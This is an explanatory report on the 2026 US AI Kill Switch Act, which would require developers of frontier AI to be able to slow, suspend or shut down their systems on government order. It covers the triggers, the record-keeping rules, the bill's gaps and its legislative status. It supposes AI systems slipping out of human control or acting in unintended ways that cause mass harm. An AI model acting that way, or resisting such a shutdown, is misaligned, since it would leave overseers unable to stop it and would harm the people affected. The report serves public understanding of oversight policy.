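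Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

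TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that an order under the bill could follow a loss of control, or unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill is more direct than the EU's stop-button clause about who has authority and what evidence is needed. But an official who waits for the death or damage threshold would act only after a disaster, so the bill's value as prevention depends on how early the government can recognise a loss of control.

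The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and records of its activity after a stop, which would help investigators. According to Perez, the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply, or set the order in which developers should apply the measures. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

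In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill had gone to a House subcommittee but had not become law when Perez surveyed the field in early October.
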